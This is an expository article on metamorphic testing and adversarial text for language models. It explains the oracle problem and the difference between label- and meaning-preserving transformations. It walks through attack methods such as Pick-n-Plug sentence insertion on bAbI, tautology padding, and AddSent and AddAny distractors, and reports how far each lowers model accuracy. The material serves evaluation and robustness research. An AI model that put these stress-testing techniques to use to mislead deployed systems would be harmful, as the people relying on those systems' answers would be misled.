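# Metamorphic relations for generating adversarial text whose correct answer is known without human checking

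## How a rule can stand in for a human label

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody can readily say what the correct output would be. The tester runs a program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related in the way correct outputs would have to be. Software engineers first used the method on conventional programs such as numerical routines, compilers and search engines, and applied it to language-processing software more recently. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched the literature for *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, and the earliest papers that met their criteria dated from 2018. The method is now also used to test large language models, which produce text in reply to written instructions. Text is plentiful but human judgements about it are expensive, so a rule that supplies the judgement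 automatically is useful.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to determine whether an output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the usual oracle is a human label, which someone assigns after reading the review. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one would cost too much.

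Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that language models make the problem worse. Their failures can be rare and depend on small differences in phrasing, so a tester may need millions of inputs to gain confidence, far more than annotators can label. Teams that build on a ready-made model usually have no labelled training data either, so they have none to set aside for testing. For open-ended tasks, annotators may not even agree on which answers are correct.

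Metamorphic testing began when Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed building new tests from the ones a program passes, which testers normally put aside. One of their examples is a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations. Given three equations, it returned the solution (0, 0, ⅓). Substitution confirms that this is correct, so checking the answer would not have exposed the fault. The order of the equations does not affect the solution, but when the second and third were swapped, the program reported that no solution existed.

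*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) introduces the idea with the sine function, which is now the standard illustration. Suppose a program gives −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say whether that is right. But sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on both 12 and π − 12 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the correct value of sin(12).

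### The definition, and three symbols

A metamorphic relation is a rule that if two or more inputs stand in a given relation, their correct outputs must stand in a given relation too. Cho and colleagues write it as an implication from an input relation Rᵢ to an output relation Rₒ:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here f is the function that gives the correct output. In the sine example, the input relation is x₂ = π − x₁ and the output relation is f(x₂) = f(x₁). The original input x₁ is called the source input, and x₂, which the tester derives from it, is called the follow-up input.

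A metamorphic relation must involve at least two inputs (n ≥ 2). Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Metamorphic Testing* that −1 ≤ sin(x) ≤ 1 is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns a single input, even though a program that breaks it is certainly faulty. The output relation does not have to be equality. For example, adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results, and a tester can check this inequality just as easily.

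A relation of this kind is a fact about f, the function that the program ought to compute. The tester then puts the program in the place of f and looks at whether the relation still holds. With language it is easy to lose sight of this difference between the correct answer and the answer a system happens to give, so it helps to have separate symbols:

- f(x) is the correct answer for a text x on a given task.
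- m(x) is the answer that the model gives.
- T(x) is the follow-up text that the transformation T produces from x.

The task and the instruction to the model stay the same throughout, and T alters only the text. Most rules for text have equality as their output relation. Such a rule is valid for x when

f(T(x)) = f(x).

The follow-up text is adversarial when, in addition, m(x) = f(x) and m(T(x)) ≠ m(x). Putting these together gives

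m(T(x)) ≠ m(x) = f(x) = f(T(x)),

so the model is wrong on T(x), and the correct answer there is simply the label of x carried over. One labelled text can in this way supply the labels for as many variants as T can generate.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this style of testing to language software with a toolkit called CheckList, in which rules that require equal outputs are called invariance tests. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) describes these tests as checking whether a pair of outputs fits the expected relation, without establishing whether either output is correct.

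### What a violation proves

Often the tester has no label for the source text either, and so cannot check whether m(x) = f(x). If the rule is valid, a violation still shows that the model got at least one of the two texts wrong, because x and T(x) have the same correct answer and two different outputs cannot both match it. Exactly one output is wrong if the task allows only two answers, but both may be wrong if it allows three or more.

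*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this argument where no human could supply f. The paper tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person, on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling. In such positions, rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect who should win. The engine scores a position from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In 0.09% of the positions, or about 180, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. At least one score in each of those cases was badly off, but we can't tell which from the comparison alone.

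Finding out which output is wrong takes a separate judgement. Cho and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered "neutral" for one pair of sentences and "entailment" after a paraphrase. The program could flag the mismatch by itself, but a reader had to judge that "neutral" was correct, because in the hypothesis a man was performing, while the premise could also be true if he were playing at home.

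Finding no violation proves much less than finding one. If m(x) = m(T(x)), the model may be right on both inputs or wrong on both. For example, a classifier that labels every review positive would pass every invariance test for sentiment.

A tester can measure how many wrong answers the rules miss by running them on texts that do have labels. Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 such tests on three language models. In about 27% of them, the relation held although the model's answer to the source text was wrong, and in about 11%, the relation broke although that answer was right. These overall figures are somewhat imprecise because some of the tasks have free-form answers that are hard to mark automatically. Natural language inference has three possible answers, which a program can compare exactly. In 23% of the tests on that task, the source answer was wrong but the relation held, and in 6%, the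 source answer was wrong and the relation broke, so the rules missed roughly four in five wrong answers to source texts.

The results for conventional programs look far better. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations per program was enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. The two results measure different things, however. A fault in a program is detected as soon as any one input breaks any one relation, whereas a language model's wrong answer to a particular text is detected only if that text or its variants break a relation. The failure rate, meaning violations divided by tests run, is therefore a poor substitute for an error rate, because it can be low even when the model consistently makes many errors.

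Many language models generate text partly at random, so m(x) can differ between two runs on the same input. A violation still means that one of the answers was wrong, but the transformation may not have caused the error.

### Why one word matters more than one pixel

Much of the thinking about adversarial inputs comes from image recognition, where researchers add noise too faint for a person to see and the classifier changes its answer. Nobody needs to relabel the picture, because what it shows depends on a pattern across thousands of pixels, and a program can shift each pixel's value by a tiny amount without disturbing that pattern.

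Text can't be changed in such small steps. The smallest word-level edit adds, drops or replaces a whole word, and even a slight change to a sentence can completely change its correct label, as *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) notes. Choosing a replacement that is statistically close to the original word does little to prevent this. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) looked up the nearest neighbour of the television network "ABC" in a space that places words by their patterns of use, and got "NBC", a different company. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes one that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". This made the sentiment of the text positive, so a classifier that changed its answer accordingly would have been right.

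Researchers who enlarge training sets therefore tend to treat label preservation as a matter of probability. According to the survey *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), many text transformations have only a high probability of keeping the label, which researchers call the "safety" of the method.

### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

A transformation is label-preserving if it doesn't change the correct output, and meaning-preserving if it doesn't change what the text says. Preserving meaning is usually stricter, since most labels depend on only part of a text's meaning.

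Jia and Liang change what a paragraph says without changing the correct answer to a question about it. One of their paragraphs is about quarterbacks in the Super Bowl, and the question asks who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. They add a sentence at the end about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". This adds a new claim, but the answer is still John Elway. Inserted text that is meant to have no bearing on the correct answer is called a distractor. An image classifier fooled by invisible noise is too sensitive to a change that does not matter, whereas a model that answers "Jeff Dean" is not sensitive enough to the difference between a sentence that answers the question and one that only shares words with it.

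Less commonly, a change preserves a text's meaning but alters its correct label. Replacing the full stops in a film review with exclamation marks leaves the opinion the same, but if the task is to score how strong the sentiment is, the correct score arguably goes up. The catalogue of relations that Cho and colleagues compiled lists this change with "stronger" as the expected result. A rule requiring the score to stay the same would be invalid for that task, although it might work well for sorting reviews into positive and negative.

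Whether a transformation preserves labels therefore depends on the task. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) gives the example of inserting random words, which generally preserves a text's topic but breaks its grammar. So this T is valid when f(x) is the topic, but not when f(x) is whether the text is grammatical.

### What "without human checking" means

Someone still has to look at the rule and decide that f(T(x)) = f(x) holds for the texts and the task in question, which Terragni calls "a one-time effort". A program then generates the follow-up texts, runs the model and compares the outputs, and no one judges the individual texts. If the tester uses source labels, people may well have assigned them, but they come from an existing dataset. Jia and Liang's main experiment does not meet this standard, because crowdworkers corrected and vetted each inserted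 sentence before it went into the test.

This works only if the rule holds for every text to which the program applies it. Mathematical rules can often be proved, but their limits still need to be stated. For example, the 1998 report by Chen and colleagues includes a rule for route-finding programs that the shortest distance from one point to another equals the shortest distance back. This is true of a network in which all links run both ways, but false in general if some are one-way. Segura and colleagues call such limits preconditions. Published rules can also contain mistakes. *Metamorphic Relation Based Adversarial Attacks on Differentiable Neural Computer* (Chan, Ma and colleagues, 2018) gives sin(x + π) = sin(x) as an example, although adding π flips the sign. A tester who used that rule would report almost every output of a correct program as an error.

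A rule about language can seldom be proved. Cho and colleagues describe a relation for text "more as a guideline", because one rule can have many implementations and some won't work as intended. Their misspelling rule was meant to leave a question understandable, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul". A person who approves the rule "replacing a word with a synonym leaves the sentiment unchanged" is in effect approving a very large number of sentences they have never seen.

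Even a modest share of invalid cases can distort test results. Suppose a program applies a rule to 1,000 texts, and in 50 of them the correct answer changes when the rule says it should not. A flawless model would change its answer on those 50, and the tester would record 50 violations, all false alarms. A weaker model that also went wrong on 50 of the valid follow-up texts would produce 100 violations, half of them genuine. So the same rule gives less trustworthy results as models improve. Invalid cases can also hide errors, because a model that wrongly keeps its old answer when the correct one has changed will pass. Measured false alarm rates for text vary widely between rules and tasks. Fluri and colleagues mainly avoid the problem by using rules that hold without exception, and accept that they may find fewer errors as a result.

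### Testing a model and attacking it

The same transformations can be used to test a model or to attack it. In testing, the program applies T to a sample of texts and reports the share that make the model fail, which estimates its failure rate under that kind of change. In an attack, the program tries many changes to each text and keeps whichever one makes the model fail. Jia and Liang did both. One version of their method ran the model on up to five candidate sentences and kept the most damaging, while another added a randomly chosen sentence without running the model. Searching can find more failures than random sampling. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many when they replaced random chess positions with a search that favoured inconsistent ones.

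An error rate obtained by searching is close to the worst case and doesn't measure how often errors occur in ordinary use. Searching also makes exceptions to the rule a bigger problem. The program selects texts on which the model's answer changes, so it will count texts whose correct answer has changed along with the real failures, unless something else screens them out.

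## Inserting sentences from an unrelated story

Jia and Liang relied on people to vet the distractors in their main experiment. Chan and colleagues wanted to avoid this check, so in 2018 they proposed inserting sentences from a different kind of story, one that states nothing the question could depend on. The sentences are grammatical because they come from existing data, and the correct answer should stay the same because it doesn't depend on them. Chan and colleagues tried this in a small artificial world, where they could check how far that assumption holds.

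### The stories and the model

The stories come from bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. A program simulates people who walk between rooms and pick up or put down objects, and it turns each event into a short sentence. Because the program keeps track of the simulated world, it can also compute the correct answer to any question about it. A task typically has four people, six places and three objects, and the entire English collection uses only 156 different words. Chan and colleagues chose four of the tasks:

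- Task 3 follows people and objects from room to room and asks, for example, where the apple was before it was in the kitchen.
- Task 15 states which animals fear which others and that Gertrude is a sheep, then asks what Gertrude is afraid of.
- Task 16 gives the species and colours of several named animals and asks for a colour that is missing. The answer is the colour of another animal of the same species.
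- Task 19 describes which room lies north, south, east or west of which, and asks for the route from one room to another.

They attacked a differentiable neural computer, a 2016 design now mainly of historical interest. It combines a neural network, called the controller, with a separate table of numbers that serves as its memory. The controller reads the story one word at a time. At each word it can read, write or erase rows of the table, and it outputs a word when the text calls for an answer.

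Chan and colleagues used a pre-trained version from *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (Franke, Niehues and Waibel, 2018). This version has 192 rows of memory and a second network that reads the text backwards, so the model has information about the question while it processes the story. Franke and colleagues trained it on all 20 tasks together, without labelling the stories by task. On unaltered test stories, it got 1.6% of the answers wrong on task 3 and none wrong on tasks 15, 16 and 19.

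### Pick-n-Plug and Pick-Permute-Plug

Chan and colleagues call their basic method Pick-n-Plug. It alters a story from a "target task" by adding sentences from a "source task":

1. The tester chooses a target task and a source task whose stories state different kinds of fact.
2. In the "pick" step, the program selects a random statement from a source story, along with the statements that directly follow it. Taking consecutive sentences keeps the inserted text coherent.
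3. In the "plug" step, the program inserts this block into the target story, either before the first sentence or right before the question.
4. The model answers the original question, and the program compares its answer with the original correct answer.

In the notation of the previous section, the transformation is T(x) = plug(pick(x)), and the claim is that f(T(x)) = f(x).

Suppose a task 19 story contains the sentence "The office is south of the hallway" and the question asks how to get from the office to the hallway. The answer is "north". The program adds a sentence from task 3, "Mary journeyed to the hallway." This doesn't change where the rooms are, so the answer is still "north".

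One of the successful attacks used a longer story of this type. The hallway was north of the office and the kitchen was north of the hallway, so the route from the office to the kitchen was north and then north again. The model answered this correctly. When four sentences about John and Mary walking around the building were added before the question, it answered south and then east. The garden was south of the office, and the story described no way east from there.

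Pick-Permute-Plug adds a step in the middle, T(x) = plug(permute(pick(x))). The name is misleading because "permute" here means replacing words inside the inserted sentences with others of the same kind, such as one room or person with another. Changing the order of words is a separate family of transformations. "Mary journeyed to the hallway" can become "Mary journeyed to the office" or "John journeyed to the office". Chan and colleagues call the replacements "synonyms", in quotation marks, although they differ in meaning from the original words.

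The extra step produces many more variants from the same source sentences. It also makes searching easy, because a program can swap one word at a time, measure the model's confidence in a chosen wrong answer, and keep the swaps that increase it.

### How much the insertions hurt

Chan and colleagues inserted sentences from each of the four tasks into the other three, which gives 12 pairs. For each pair, they tried both positions and inserted either one to four sentences or a full block, which is everything in a source story up to its first question. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers when the insertion came right before the question.

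| Target task (error without insertion) | Source task | One sentence | Four sentences | Full block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (1.6) | 15 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 22.4 |
| | 16 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 26.0 |
| | 19 | 6.4 | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| 15 (0) | 3 | 0.7 | 13.9 | 98.5 |
| | 16 | 1.4 | 23.1 | 60.3 |
| | 19 | 3.3 | 55.0 | 65.8 |
| 16 (0) | 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 94.2 |
| | 15 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 12.9 |
| | 19 | 0.6 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| 19 (0) | 3 | 0.3 | 1.75 | 51.4 |
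| | 15 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 37.0 |
| | 16 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 36.1 |

These are real error rates because bAbI supplies the correct answers. The program picked the inserted sentences at random, so the rates are not worst cases.

Inserting a single sentence raised the error rate by less than five percentage points in all 24 conditions, counting both positions, and by less than one point in 13 of them. Four sentences from task 19 raised the error on task 15 from 0% to 55%, but four sentences from task 3 hardly affected task 16. The largest effect came from full blocks of task 3, which raised the error on task 15 to 98.5%. The journal version, *Breaking neural reasoning architectures with metamorphic relation-based adversarial examples* (Chan, Ma and colleagues, 2021), describes this worst case as a fall in accuracy from 100% to 1.5%.

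Long insertions generally caused more errors right before the question than before the story. For full blocks, this held for 11 of the 12 pairs. The exception was task 15 text inserted in task 16 stories, where the error rate was 27.4% before the story and 12.9% before the question. With only one or two sentences, neither position was consistently worse.

When few sentences were inserted, those from task 19 tended to do the most harm. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because they contain more information. "The office is east of the garden" describes both the office and the garden, whereas a typical sentence from the other three tasks changes one fact about one person, animal or object. But this can't explain the results for full blocks, where task 3 did the most damage to all three of its targets. Task 3 stories are exceptionally long, so their full blocks are too.

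### The overwritten-memory explanation

Chan and colleagues think that the model erases some of the facts needed for the answer to store the inserted ones. This would explain why inserting more sentences does more harm, and why the harm is usually greatest when a long insertion comes after the story, when the relevant facts are already in memory. They propose that sentences placed before the story instead cause the model to attend to the wrong details from the start.

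To test whether the model was running out of space, Chan and colleagues varied its memory from half to 32 times the original size. This required no retraining because the controller can work with any number of rows. They attacked task 3 with four sentences from task 19, and task 19 with four from task 3, then repeated both attacks with four more sentences before the story. Memories 1.5 to 2 times the original size reduced errors by 9% to 24%. With still larger memories, errors rose again, eventually above the original level. Even at the best memory size, the model got 15.6% of task 3 questions wrong with four sentences inserted before the question, compared with 20.4% at the original size.

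This is weak evidence either way. Errors on unaltered stories also rose as the memory grew, probably because the controller had learned to manage 192 rows and could not handle thousands. That increase in errors might have hidden any benefit from the extra space. Retraining the controller for each memory size would separate the two effects.

The error rates suggest that overwriting is not the whole explanation. Task 16 has only four possible colours, as Franke and colleagues note, so a model that had lost every fact in the story but still named a colour should be wrong about 75% of the time. With a full block from task 3 before the question, the tested model was wrong 94.2% of the time. The most likely reason is that it often gave the wrong kind of answer, such as the name of a room, as if it were still doing task 3. Counting the wrong answers by type would show whether this happened.

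Chan and colleagues also compared the model's internal signals on three versions of a task 19 story. The first was unaltered. The second had four sentences from task 3 added, and the model still answered correctly. For the third, they changed the room names in those four sentences until the model made a mistake. While the model processed the question, the signals that control reading, writing and erasing memory differed more from those for the unaltered story when the attack succeeded than when it failed. For example, the average similarity of the "write keys", which select where to store information, was 0.963 for the successful attack and 0.979 for the unsuccessful one, where 1 means identical direction. This is consistent with the insertion disrupting the memory, but a model that is about to give a different answer will probably have different signals whatever the cause. Three inputs are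 also too few to show a general pattern.

### The closed world behind the guarantee

The simulator records where each person and object is and has been, which rooms adjoin, which species an animal belongs to, and everything else that matters in a story. The correct answer depends on only some of these records, and inserting a sentence is safe if it leaves those records unchanged. The world is also closed, meaning that the answer follows from the stated facts and the rules of the task, so no outside knowledge can connect Mary's walk to the position of the kitchen.

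Most of the 12 pairs meet this condition easily. Even movements and maps, which both involve rooms, do not conflict. Weston and colleagues allow people in the simulation to walk only between connected places, so a journey is some evidence that two rooms adjoin. But it never includes a compass direction, and the question in task 19 asks for directions.

Tasks 15 and 16 are less clearly separate, because both contain sentences that assign a named animal to a species, such as "Gertrude is a sheep" in Task 15 and "Lily is a swan" in Task 16. But their vocabulary differs. Task 16 uses five names and four species, and neither Gertrude nor sheep is among them. Pick-n-Plug copies sentences unchanged, so the difference in vocabulary is enough to protect the results in the table.

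Pick-Permute-Plug can remove that protection. Changing words only in the inserted sentences does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, contrary to what Chan and colleagues argue. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers* (2019) prints a task 16 story in which Brian is a lion. The only other lion is white, so Brian should be white too. The only rhino in the story is gray. Replacing the name and species in "Gertrude is a sheep" from task 15 could produce "Brian is a rhino." With that sentence added, Brian could be white or gray, and the question no longer has a single correct answer. The swaps in Chan and colleagues' matched set do not have this problem, because they changed only the rooms that people walked to in a story about a map.

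A poor choice of source task is enough to break the basic method as well. Here is a story in the style of task 1, which asks only where someone is:

> Sandra went to the garden. Daniel moved to the kitchen. Sandra travelled to the bathroom. Where is Sandra?

The answer is "bathroom". Task 3 also contains movements, and one of its stories might supply this sentence:

> Sandra journeyed to the hallway.

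If the program inserts the sentence about Sandra right before the question, the correct answer becomes "hallway", so f(T(x)) ≠ f(x). A model that follows the story correctly will then fail the test, and one that ignores the new sentence will pass. If the sentence goes before the story instead, the rule holds, because Sandra's later movements replace the earlier one. But that position is no safer in general. In Task 7, which asks how many objects a person is holding, an apple picked up in the inserted sentence would still count at the end of the story.

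Such cases would not be rare. Suppose both stories use the same four people and six rooms, and the inserted sentence moves a random person to a random room. The sentence has a 1/4 chance of naming the person in the question and a 5/6 chance of naming a room other than the correct answer. The rule would then be wrong in 5/24, or about 21%, of the altered stories.

In bAbI, a tester could catch all of these cases by running the combined story through the simulator and recomputing the answer. But a tester who can do that already has a test oracle and does not need the metamorphic relation. The relation is useful for texts that have no simulator, but for those texts nobody has a complete list of the facts that an answer depends on. Chan and colleagues suggest only that pairs of unrelated text collections "would potentially have this property."

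*BABILong*, a later benchmark by Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), scatters the sentences of a bAbI story through passages from English-language books and asks the original question. The tester can use the books to make the input as long as they want, up to millions of words, and the program reuses the bAbI answer as the label. This is Pick-n-Plug with a novel as the source. However, novels often describe people called Mary or John walking into kitchens and gardens, and such a sentence, read literally, could change the answer in the same way as Sandra's walk to the hallway. Kuratov and colleagues rely on worked examples in the prompt and the difference in style between the short bAbI sentences and the surrounding prose to let a model tell which sentences count. The label's correctness therefore depends partly on the assumption that the question refers only to the bAbI story.

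The design remained in use well after the differentiable neural computer had gone out of fashion. As late as June 2026, *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) used the BABILong version of task 3 because even leading models still fell short of the maximum score. Part of the difficulty comes from the task itself, though. When Kuratov and colleagues gave models from 2024 the task 3 stories without any book text, the median accuracy was only 38%. Testing the unpadded story first, as they did, keeps a tester from blaming the insertion for errors the model would have made anyway.

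### Distraction or unfamiliar length

A full block adds irrelevant facts and also makes the story much longer than others of its type. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) reports that bAbI task 3 stories have 51.9 sentences on average, while those of many other tasks have about six. The blocks in the attack may have been somewhat shorter, since they stopped at the first question and a story can contain several, but they were probably still many times longer than the stories they were inserted into. The rise in error on task 15, from 13.9% with four sentences from task 3 to 98.5% with a full block, could therefore come from the additional facts, the additional length or both.

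Length alone can't explain some of the other results. On task 15, adding four sentences from task 16 caused more errors than adding four from task 3 (23.1% against 13.9%), although task 16's sentences, such as "Lily is white", are shorter than task 3's, such as "John travelled to the kitchen". In the matched set of inputs, the successful and unsuccessful attacks were the same length and differed only in the names of a few rooms.

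The attacks on task 3 are even more informative. Inserting a full block from task 19, about five sentences judging by the example that Chan and colleagues print, raised the error from 1.6% to 26.5%. Task 3 stories already vary from 4 to 320 statements, according to Kuratov and colleagues, so five more should hardly make the length less familiar to the model. The errors must have come from the content of the sentences, or from their presence in a story where the model had never seen such sentences before.

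The question is still open for task 3 blocks in short stories. Franke and colleagues trained the model on texts of up to 800 words, and it answered questions about long task 3 stories almost perfectly, so the total length was not new to it. But it had never had to retain who fears wolves through dozens of sentences about something else. A control for this must lengthen the story without adding new kinds of fact.

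Choosing such text is hard because its length alone can hurt the performance of current language models. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reached this conclusion by first using blank space as padding and then masking the distracting text so that the model could not attend to it at all. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens, or word pieces.

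*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that masking itself caused much of the loss in accuracy. In a test of retrieving information from 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96% to 99% when neutral filler was visible and 48% to 54% when the same filler was masked. Masking leaves long gaps between the positions of the remaining words, and a model never encounters such gaps in training. Blank space can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, a small model scored 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral filler and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

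The differentiable neural computer processes text differently, so these figures do not carry over to it, but the lesson about controls does. The padding should be visible and look like text the model knows. For a task 15 story, a tester could add task 15 statements irrelevant to the question, repeating them if necessary to match the length of the task 3 block. In another condition, the tester could repeat a single task 3 sentence to the same length, which would add foreign text but hardly any new information. If the task 15 padding caused nearly as many errors as the original task 3 block, length would be the main problem. If only the original block caused that many errors, the overwriting explanation would be much more plausible. If the repeated sentence caused as many errors as the original block while the task 15 padding caused few, the problem would be mixing two kinds of story in one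 text.

Tamari and colleagues provide independent evidence that mixing is difficult for models trained on bAbI. They took models that got more than 99% of the original questions right and tested them on stories that combined skills from separate tasks, such as keeping track of objects and working out who "he" refers to. Accuracy fell by 30% to 50% for models that had first learned from large amounts of general text, and by 50% to 80% for models built specially for bAbI. Their test is harder than Pick-n-Plug in one respect, because a model needs both kinds of sentence to find the answer and can't ignore one of them. But the results show that near-perfect scores on separate tasks are little evidence that a model can handle stories that combine them.

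If unfamiliar combinations are the main problem, training on mixed stories should help. In the 2021 version, Chan and colleagues also found that their framework could be a simple, scalable way to make the model more robust. Pick-n-Plug is well suited to producing training data because every altered story comes with its answer. A model trained this way would still need testing on source tasks left out of its training, since it might only have learned to ignore the kinds of inserted sentence it had seen.

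## Inserting irrelevant sentences into ordinary text

Pick-n-Plug relies on the closed world of bAbI, but news articles, encyclopedia paragraphs and maths problems don't have a closed world. Researchers who insert sentences into ordinary text therefore need another reason to believe that f(T(x)) = f(x). Some choose a sentence on a different topic, and others add one that is true in any situation. Jia and Liang copied the question and changed its names and numbers. In other attacks, a program searches for a phrase that misleads the model, and the researchers consider afterwards whether it is irrelevant.

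### A sentence on another topic

The simplest approach is to take text from an unrelated source. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,766 questions from 11 existing benchmarks, which test reading of retrieved documents, reasoning, use of software tools, and "alignment" matters such as social bias. A program added randomly chosen documents in one condition and old conversations between other users and a chatbot in another. Some of this text could be relevant to the question by chance, so Lee and colleagues used a language model and a set of rules to look for passages that contained the question or relevant information, and found none.

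Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without added text, 70.8 with random documents and 62.5 with random conversations. The added length may explain part of this drop, since most of the additions ran to more than 12,000 tokens and no condition used neutral padding of the same length.

The effect also varied widely between tasks. Random conversations lowered the model's score only from 65.6 to 64.8 on SealQA, a set of search questions, but from 74.8 to 40.0 as a shop's customer service agent. Conversations contain requests as well as facts, so an agent might act on an old request as if it were current, which would also be an error, but a different one from using an irrelevant fact.

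### A statement that is always true

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues argued in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) that Jia and Liang's insertions would not preserve the correct label in natural language inference. One of their premises is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", which entails the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent". Suppose a program adds the unrelated clause "and its longest river flows north" to the hypothesis. The premise contains no information about rivers, so it no longer entails the whole hypothesis, and the correct label changes from entailment to neutral.

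The risk that inserted text changes the correct label depends on the label and on where the text goes. If a hypothesis contradicts the premise, it will still do so after the text is added to the hypothesis, because a statement joined by "and" is false if either part is false. Adding an unrelated fact to the premise is also fairly safe, since anything that followed from the original premise still follows.

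Naik and colleagues avoided the problem by adding tautologies, statements that are true in every situation. If p is the premise and h the hypothesis, then "p and true" is equivalent to p, and "h and true" is equivalent to h, so the relation between them cannot change. They made three test sets from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of text:

- "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis
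- "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis
- "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise

The model with the best score on the original pairs fell from 74.2% accuracy to 47.2%, 39.5% and 48.2% respectively, where random guessing would give 33%. For all seven systems compared, "and false is not true" lowered accuracy more than "and true is true". Neither phrase adds any information, so the likely cause is the word "not". Naik and colleagues had earlier examined one model's mistakes and found that strong negation words often led it to answer "contradiction".

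Three annotators also labeled altered pairs. Their labels matched the original ones in 91% of cases for the first set and 85% for the set with long premises. This is similar to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so the mismatches are not evidence that the tautologies changed the answers.

Adding a tautology preserves the correct answer by logic, which is a stronger guarantee than adding a sentence on another topic can give, at least for tasks that depend only on what a text states. But people don't write "and true is true" in ordinary text. Errors on such inputs show that a model relies on superficial cues, but they don't show how often normal irrelevant sentences would mislead it.

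### A near-copy of the question

Jia and Liang wanted a sentence that looks as if it answers the question but doesn't. Their main method, AddSent, works on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. One question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" AddSent turns it into a distractor in four steps:

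1. The program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, and names and numbers with words that have similar patterns of use. This gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program cannot change any word, it leaves the paragraph unaltered.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang had prepared one for each of 26 types, and here the program picks "Central Park".
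3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the sentence. Three others then remove versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the correct answer.

The program adds the distractor to the end of the paragraph, because a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. The changes in step 1 should keep the distractor from affecting the correct answer. For example, a sentence about NBC's foreign distribution does not answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution, even if they share many words.

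Jia and Liang tested 16 models on 1,000 questions and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the words of a model's answer match those of the correct one. The average fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent, which uses the most damaging version of each inserted sentence, and to about 47 with AddOneSent, which picks a version at random. When the four models they studied most closely went wrong under AddSent, the wrong answer came from the inserted sentence 96.6% of the time.

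People did much better. The majority answer of three crowdworkers scored 92.6 on the original questions, and this fell by 13.1 points on AddSent and 3.4 points on AddOneSent. The fall on AddSent is larger mostly because AddSent takes the worst outcome from up to five versions of a paragraph, each answered by a different group of people, which allows up to five chances for an ordinary mistake. When people got a question right originally but wrong with the distractor, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the inserted sentence. The fall of 3.4 points is therefore the better estimate of how much the distractors affected people, though even a valid distractor can mislead a careless reader.

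For a more direct check, Jia and Liang read 100 randomly chosen cases in which one model had failed. Only one distractor could count as an answer to the question. The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which barely changed the meaning. This is reassuring, because a sample of failures should contain more invalid cases than a sample of all the texts. But the crowdworkers had already removed the sentences they considered incompatible. Jia and Liang report no such check of the raw output of step 3, so their result does not show that the program would reliably produce valid texts without the crowdworkers.

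For training, Jia and Liang used the raw sentences, because crowdsourcing corrections for the whole training set would have cost too much. They retrained the BiDAF model on the original data plus one altered copy of each example. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed. They then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers, using "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean", for example. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

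### A phrase found by search

A tester can also have a program search for any words that cause errors, even if they don't form a sensible sentence. Jia and Liang's AddAny starts with ten random common words. It repeatedly tries replacing each one with words from the question and from a list of common words, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected score most. AddAny lowered the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. The program does nothing to avoid contradicting the correct answer, but its output is gibberish, and Jia and Liang found no contradictions in the 100 failures they checked. The sequences were also fairly specific to their targets, since those made for one of the two model designs left the other with an F1 of 49 to 61.

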